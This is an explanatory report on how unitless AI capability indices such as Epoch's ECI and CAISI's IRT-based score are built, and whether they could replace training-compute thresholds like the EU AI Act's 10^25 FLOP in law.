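# Unitless capability scores for AI models and their use as legal thresholds

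## Why lawmakers want a measure of AI capability

A capability score is a single number that sums up how well an AI model did on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The European Union and several American states now put extra duties on companies that build the most capable models, so lawmakers need a way to define which models are covered. So far they have mostly used the amount of arithmetic that went into training the model. Companies can count this fairly easily, but it has become a weaker indicator of what the finished model can do. A direct score of capability is the obvious candidate to supplement or replace it.

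Capability scores are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives two common examples: Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, which has 204 tasks. An MMLU result is easy to interpret because it is the percentage of correct answers. But once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their results bunch together near the maximum and no longer separate one model from another. Researchers call this saturation, and MMLU reached it some time ago. Researchers then move to harder tests, and a 60% on the new test has no obvious relation to a 90% on the old one. Combining many benchmarks into one score is partly meant to solve this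 problem.

The drawback is that the resulting number has no unit. An American credit score, which runs from 300 to 850, has no unit either. A score of 720 is useful only because lenders know how people with that score have repaid in the past, and how they compare with people at 640. GPT-5's score of 150 is similar. Epoch AI chose that value, along with 130 for an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other models' scores take their meaning from those two.

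A threshold is the value at or above which a legal duty applies. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites this rule as a precedent for AI thresholds, which lawmakers have based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy roughly 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

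### How current laws pick out the most advanced models

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union. Article 51 sets out which models fall under the stricter rules. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to qualify and a shortcut.

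The first route is a capability test. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. These capabilities should be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second route is a decision by the Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and reach among businesses and individual users.

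Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Capability is therefore formally the primary test, with compute as a proxy. But the article names no particular benchmark or passing score, so 10^25 is the only number in it that a company can check its model against.

Providers of models above that number must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

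Experts and governments have argued for more than a year that the 10^25 threshold is out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a second-hand summary of an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had still not committed to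 a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

As of early December 2026, the legal threshold is still 10^25, and no formal proposal to replace it appears to be public. The regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 mainly gave companies more time on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, and the consolidated text of that date keeps 10^25. The scientific panel's agenda for its 23 November meeting covered evaluations and several kinds of risk, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold.

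American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also combines compute and revenue.

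The revenue trigger depends only on the company's sales. It spares small developers the paperwork, but it also exempts a company with modest sales from the heavier duties, however capable its model is and however much computing went into it.

### The case for training compute

Much of the appeal of training compute is that a developer can work it out with a short calculation. Erben and colleagues describe two ways. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The other starts from the model. For the standard kind of language model the usual rule of thumb is

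C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data comes to about 10^25 FLOP. If the two methods give very different answers for the same model, a regulator has reason to ask why.

A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can estimate C before the model exists. Heim and Koessler emphasize this because some precautions, such as protecting a model against theft during training, only make sense early. A benchmark result comes too late for that. More compute also costs more money. They estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold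 in that range exempts nearly all universities and small firms.

They also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model. Outsiders can also, in principle, check how much compute a developer used, since cloud companies can measure a customer's usage without seeing the model or its data.

This advantage of compute remains largely unrealized. Erben and colleagues point out that regulators may need new legal powers to get such data from cloud companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that several civil-society groups complained in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluations.

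Even defenders of compute thresholds want them to have a limited role. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter", a cheap way to find models that deserve a closer look, after which evaluations of the model itself should determine what safeguards it needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by a group of experts for the state's governor in 2025, also favoured compute over other cost-based thresholds but advised combining it with other measures. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study. Still, critics of compute thresholds have not produced another measure that is as cheap and available as early.

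### Why compute is losing its hold on capability

The argument for using compute rests on a series of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is therefore only a very crude proxy for risk.

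The first link is the firmest. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate compute to loss, and the relationship is fairly smooth. The second link is less smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, early versions of which scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for a nearly right answer. They may well be right, but a nearly right answer is also useless for many practical purposes. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute gives some guidance to average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task.

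Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that, for language models, algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If a certain capability took C₀ FLOP at the start, then t months later it takes about

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/9)

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of ten in thirty months. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach when the Act was adopted would then take about 10^24 now, well under the Act's threshold. The factor of ten is only an illustration, because the nine-month figure comes from older models and may not hold today.

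Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold a year, it grows 32-fold in thirty months. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP that was near the frontier (the most capable models of the day) when the law passed would now be far behind it.

A regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but one that wants to cover only the frontier would have to raise it as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommend 10^26 because they would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledge that choosing between the aims is a policy decision that technical work cannot settle. A capability score would not settle it either, but it would let lawmakers state the first aim directly.

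Developers have also changed where they spend their computing. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers used the extra training to improve its reasoning. These percentages understate the effect on capability, because according to Heim and Koessler, enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release, but it only adds up operations, so it doesn't reflect how much a small number of well-chosen ones can improve a model.

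Other gains come after training. A developer can have a model produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate many answers and keep the best. It can also connect the model to tools and let it work through a task in steps. These methods improve results without adding to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed existing threshold regimes and found that none of them bases a duty on the computing done when a model is used.

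In distillation, a developer trains a new and often smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains much of the strong model's ability using a fraction of the original compute, which makes it hard to decide how much of the first model's compute should count towards the second. Counting only the final run makes the small model look weaker than it is, while counting everything adds the same computation to the total for every model derived from the stronger one. Erben and colleagues offer rules for distillation and other known techniques but expect new ones to make it even less clear what to count. They also warn that each definition gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

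All these problems come from measuring what went into a model when the law is concerned with what the model can do, so the Joint Research Centre has published a companion study on identifying high-impact capabilities. Heim and Koessler did not choose to measure capability in 2024 because benchmarks go out of date quickly, a developer might lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A score that combines many benchmarks might at least partly answer the first two objections, but it cannot answer the third, so some early filter would probably have to remain. It is still unclear whether such a score can identify the most capable models better than a count of operations does, and whether a score of 150 will mean the same thing after the tests and models behind the scale have changed.

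## How many test results become one score

Every capability score starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each test and a result in each cell. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls this a response matrix. Most of the cells are empty, because few people run new tests on old models and developers stop reporting old tests once their models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That left about four-fifths of the table's 6,802 cells empty. A method that turns such a table into one score per model has to account for these gaps and for some tests being much harder than others.

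### Averaging

The simplest method is to average whatever results each model has. The table below shows three invented models and two invented tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | not taken | 80% |
| Birch | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cedar | not taken | 50% | 50% |

Alder ranks first on this average and Cedar last, but Alder leads only because it did not take the hard test. Birch beat Alder on the easy test and Cedar beat Birch on the hard one, which suggests the opposite order.

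An evaluator could require every model to take every test, but that would mean leaving out most models or most tests. Even then, the average depends on which tests are included. If Birch takes a third test and gets 15%, its average drops from 60% to 45% although the model hasn't changed. The same problem arises within a single benchmark when evaluators save money by running only some of the questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) warns that an average over such a subset mixes up the model's ability with the difficulty of the questions in that subset.

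Averages also give the most influence to tests with a wide range of results. If all models score between 96% and 98% on one test and between 10% and 70% on another, the second test almost entirely determines the ranking, whether or not it is the better test.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the differences in range and then takes the weights from the data. The evaluator first standardizes each benchmark, which means subtracting the average result of all models and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary:

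z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose models average 80% on benchmark 1 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 30% on benchmark 2 with a standard deviation of 20 points. Results of 90% on benchmark 1 and 50% on benchmark 2 both become z = 1, one standard deviation above average.

Next, the evaluator looks for the weighted sum of these standardized results that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Benchmarks that rise and fall together get large weights, and a benchmark that goes its own way gets a smaller one. For example, if benchmarks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with benchmark 3, the weights are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.48, and the component captures about 76% of the variation in all three. (In matrix terms, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix.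 Its eigenvalue, 2.29, divided by the number of benchmarks gives the 76%.)

The last step is to turn the weights into a formula for raw percentages. With only benchmarks 1 and 2, both weights are 0.707, so

score = 0.707 × (x₁ − 80)/10 + 0.707 × (x₂ − 30)/20
= 0.0707x₁ + 0.0354x₂ − 6.72

A model that gets 90% on benchmark 1 and 50% on benchmark 2 scores 1.41. One percentage point on benchmark 1 counts twice as much as one on benchmark 2, because results on benchmark 1 vary half as widely. Once the weights and the constant are fixed, a developer can calculate a new model's score with simple arithmetic, which is attractive for a legal rule. One proposal for the EU AI Act uses a score based on principal component analysis (PCA).

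Standard PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the evaluator must drop models and benchmarks with missing scores or estimate those scores. The weights reflect how closely the benchmarks agree with each other, not how much they matter, so adding a near-copy of an existing benchmark gives more weight to whatever the two have in common. Because the formula is linear, a rise from 89% to 99% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, even if the last few questions are by far the hardest.

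PCA can also show how much a single score leaves out. Ho and colleagues describe an analysis by Greg Burnham, published by Epoch AI, that used essentially the same data as theirs. Burnham found that two components explained most of the variation in benchmark results. The main component roughly matched the ECI. He named the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics common among Anthropic's Claude models.

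### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and examiners still need to compare them. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Its formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. C and D are on the same scale, and only the gap between them matters. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises above the difficulty, the expected score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. This flattening accounts for saturation, because even a large gain in capability adds little to the score on a nearly saturated benchmark.

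Turned around, the formula gives a capability for each result:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where p is the score as a fraction and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. This is enough to sort out Alder, Birch and Cedar. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and set the difficulty of the easy test at 100. Alder's 80% then puts it at 113.9 and Birch's 90% puts it at 122.0. Birch also scored 30% on the hard test, which places it 8.5 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test must be at about 130.4. Cedar scored 50% on it and is therefore also at 130.4.

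The order is now Cedar, Birch, Alder. Cedar leads Alder by more than 16 points, although the two have no test in common. They can be compared because Birch took both tests, and its results show how much harder one is than the other. The formula also predicts the missing results, about 16% for Alder on the hard test and about 95% for Cedar on the easy one.

With real data the slopes are unknown too, so a single linking model is not enough. Ho and colleagues estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from their 1,324 results, using all the overlaps at once. Long chains of overlaps connect models that are years apart, and a group of models that shared no test with the others would have no definite place on the scale. This is one reason to keep benchmarks that the best models saturated long ago. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said that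 the index includes old tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, and that it left out models from before 2023 only because data on them were sparse.

An error in one model's results can distort another model's score through these links. Results that Epoch collects from outside sources often come from different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If Birch had a better scaffold on the easy test than on the hard one, the hard test would look harder than it is, and Cedar's estimated capability would be too high even if Cedar was tested correctly.

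### What the slope does

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected score on WeirdML is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 1 / (1 + 0.692) = 59%

and on ARC-AGI it is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 1 / (1 + 0.381) = 72%

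| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

(The rounded slope of 0.21 gives 24% for ARC-AGI at 140. Epoch's 25% presumably comes from the unrounded value.)

The same ten-point gain in ECI raises a model's expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Going from an expected 20% to 80% takes 2.77/a points, which is about 35 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, but WeirdML can distinguish models over a much wider range. Ho and colleagues link the slope to the mix of tasks. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of them, and the curve is steep. If their difficulty varies a lot, scores rise gradually.

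The formula also shows why a benchmark becomes less precise as models approach a perfect score. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple version of the ECI to estimate capability from one result on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The post warns readers not to take its particular curves too seriously, but the fivefold loss of precision follows from the shape of the curve. A small error in the score shifts the estimated capability by that error divided by a × p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%.

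A legal threshold would probably be set near the scores of the best models. If those models have saturated most of the benchmarks in an index, their scores will be the least certain in it. The main remedy is to add new, harder benchmarks.

### How Epoch fits the index now

Epoch AI currently uses a Bayesian model to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. For each one, the model gives a range of plausible values with a probability attached, whereas simpler methods give a single best value. The model uses only benchmark results as data and makes no assumption about how capability relates to training compute, release date or developer.

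Actual scores scatter around the curve, and the model needs a description of that scatter. Epoch uses the beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, as benchmark scores do. It sets the standard deviation to

2s × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and s is a noise level that the model estimates for each benchmark. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A noisy benchmark has less influence on the result than a consistent one. And because the noise shrinks near 100%, saturation costs less precision than in the LessWrong post's simple version: under Epoch's assumptions, a score of 95% is roughly half as precise a guide to capability as a score of 50%.

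The beta distribution has trouble with scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of these values affects the results. This is plausible because the beta formula depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, and that distance is ten times smaller at 99.9% than at 99%. The choice will affect more scores as models saturate more benchmarks.

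The response formula also doesn't determine a unique scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every expected score the same, because the gaps between them don't change. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every slope also leaves the expected scores the same. Epoch fixes the scale by requiring the difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1. It then converts the results to the published scale, using the values it chose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

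A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after Epoch normalizes them. Epoch then uses all of the model's scores, including the very high and very low ones. Ho and colleagues used a looser rule, which required results on at least four benchmarks, whatever the scores were. The stricter rule makes sense given the shape of the curve, since four scores of 98% would provide very little information about a model's capability. But it could also leave an exceptionally strong new model without an ECI until evaluators have run enough tests that are hard enough for it.

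A computer program finds the plausible values by drawing thousands of combinations of all the unknowns, drawing those that fit the data well more often than those that fit badly. Epoch normally uses four runs of 1,000 draws each and repeats the process with more draws if the runs disagree. A model's ECI is its average value over these draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Each draw includes every model, so anyone with the draws can also count how often one model scores higher than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives this kind of direct comparison and better-justified uncertainty as the benefits of the new method. Both would be useful to a regulator, who could ask how likely it is that a model exceeds a threshold.

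The probability is only as reliable as the data and assumptions behind it. The 90% interval does not account for developers training models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges can make a model look more capable than it is. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. To limit this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards that report every result. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can slightly change the scores of older models.

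Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. A very specialized model may have a low general score despite being excellent in its own field. A law about cyberattacks that used the general score could therefore miss the model most capable of carrying them out.

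### The original version of the index

Ho and colleagues used the same S-shaped curve in 2025 but fitted it by least squares. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds. Least squares gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight everywhere on the curve, while the current model assigns such a miss a lower probability at 97% than at 50%.

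They also fixed the scale differently, giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Their error bars showed how far they could move one model's capability before the overall error of the fit rose by 5%. This gives some idea of how precisely the data determine a score, but it isn't a probability, so a regulator could not have used the error bars to work out how likely a model was to be above a given value.

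The predictions fit fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% for those with more than 25. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability suggested, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers took this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize their models for different things.

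The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. Time horizon is a measure from the research organization METR, based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. This is a useful check because the fit did not use time horizons. But it is limited, because more capable models tend to do better on nearly every test, and a strong correlation across several years of progress doesn't show that the scores can distinguish between two models released in the same month.

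Ho and colleagues used the scale to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. An older estimate, a halving every nine months, is equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year. If the new figure is right, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date much faster than the older research implies. But the new estimate relies on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible values run from no improvement to 50-fold a year. That range is too wide for a regulator to base a schedule for updating a compute threshold on it.

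Both versions of the index use one overall result per benchmark, although IRT normally works with answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues made this choice because question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore enter the calculation as a single number. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would in effect count it twice, even though the answers were the same. The score is therefore influenced by how many benchmarks cover a subject, and that number depends partly on what researchers have found interesting or easy to test. Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks by June 2026. Ho and colleagues thought their own selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

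They also suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When nearly all models score close to zero on a test, the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve and give little indication of where the middle is. The estimate gets better as models improve, but the newest and hardest benchmarks also separate frontier models best.

### The US government's score

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with individual questions and tasks. The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

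probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of one task. There is no slope, so the probability rises at the same rate for every task. CAISI chose this version for its simplicity and because it predicts results well. If every model attempted every task, the formula would put the models in the same order as the share of tasks they solved, with whatever weights CAISI gave the tasks. Its main advantages over an average are that it can handle missing results and that it gives a meaning to the distance between two models.

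In April 2026, CAISI used the method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field, so a field with thousands of questions could not dominate the score. It also controlled the scaffold and the computing budget, which avoids some of the problems Epoch has with outside results but requires CAISI to run many more tests itself.

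| Model | CAISI score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

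The gap looks smaller on whole benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about 1.5 times as high. This is partly because a benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither solves, which dilute the difference. Epoch accounts for this mix with a separate slope for each benchmark, while CAISI estimates the difficulty of every task.

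CAISI also used the method after giving DeepSeek V4 Pro only some of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark called CTF-Archive-Diamond. It estimated from those results that the model would solve 32% of the full set. This saves money, but the estimate depends on the formula describing the model correctly. Separate NIST guidance on statistical models for benchmark results warns that common ways of reporting them may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

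In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI fitted one score for overall capability and a separate one for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and about the same as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity.

The choice of benchmarks can affect a score more than the formula does. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI committed to its selection before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not easily have trained on.

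CAISI's scores show a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one, as The Decoder pointed out in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI has published its formula and weights, but at least one of its benchmarks, the software-engineering test PortBench, is private. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from fully recalculating the score.

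## What the numbers on a capability scale mean

GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 on CAISI's scale. The two scales have different zeros and point sizes, so these scores don't show which model is better. Both scores are unitless in the sense that the people who built each scale chose its point size.

A ratio is also unitless, but it leaves an evaluator much less to choose. If a model solves 60% of a set of tasks and a group of people solves 40%, the ratio of their success rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 always means that the model and the people do equally well. The evaluator still has to decide what to count. For example, if a model solves 98% of the tasks and people solve 96%, the model has 1.02 times their success rate but half their failure rate. After that decision, the test results determine the number. By contrast, Epoch AI could have given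 GPT-5 a score of 1,000, or of zero, without changing any of its data or predictions.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory classifies scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without losing information. The usual classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens, a psychologist, proposed it after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and failed to agree.

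An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it measures. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where diamond gets 10 and talc gets 1. Giving diamond 50 instead would lose no information, because the numbers only show which mineral is harder.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86) are also equally spaced. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the ratio depends on the scale, and in Fahrenheit it is only 1.36.

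A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Four metres is twice two metres, and it still is after converting both to feet.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies these types to AI. A model's leaderboard rank is on an ordinal scale, its IRT capability score is on an interval scale, and its training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. Training compute is also on a ratio scale, because 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^25 FLOP in any unit. A lawmaker who replaces compute with a capability score therefore moves to a scale that supports fewer kinds of statement.

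Stevens was cautious about test scores. A later table of his, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (the kind that principal component analysis combines) as interval, with a question mark.

Some statisticians reject the classification. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that the classification's users ignore old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. One weakness is that the same numbers can belong to different types, depending on what they are meant to show. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the example of the number of correct answers on a test. Twenty correct answers are twice as many as 10, but as a measure of what students know in general, the number is usually not even ordinal, because different questions could reverse the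 students' order. The classification is still useful for drafting a law, since the law's wording shows which interpretation of the numbers it needs.

### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

In the formula behind the ECI, the expected score depends on capability C, difficulty D and slope a only through a(C − D). Take any positive number k and any number m, and set

C′ = kC + m
D′ = kD + m
a′ = a/k

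Then

a′(C′ − D′) = (a/k) × (kC + m − kD − m) = (a/k) × k(C − D) = a(C − D)

The shift m cancels in the subtraction and the stretch k cancels against the slope, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one version of the scale over another.

The capabilities that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 show what this means in practice. With k = 23.8 and m = 86.9, their values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 become 130 and 150. (Epoch's current scores use newer data and a newer method, so they differ somewhat.)

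| | Original scale | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Claude-to-GPT-5 gap as a share of the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap | 80% | 80% |

GPT-5 looks 66% more capable than GPT-4 on one scale and 20% more capable on the other, so neither percentage means anything. Comparing the gaps between scores gives 80% on both scales. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring these gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", by which OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a jump better than GPT-4. They admit that people's intuitions about models are vague, and that it is hard to say which tasks a model two jumps beyond the current best could do.

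CAISI's formula has no slope to offset k, so each additional point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but its zero is as arbitrary as Epoch's.

### Whether ten points mean the same everywhere

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That would follow if the ECI were an interval scale. But the derivation above kept the S-shaped curve fixed, and the scale can be changed in many more ways if the curve can change too.

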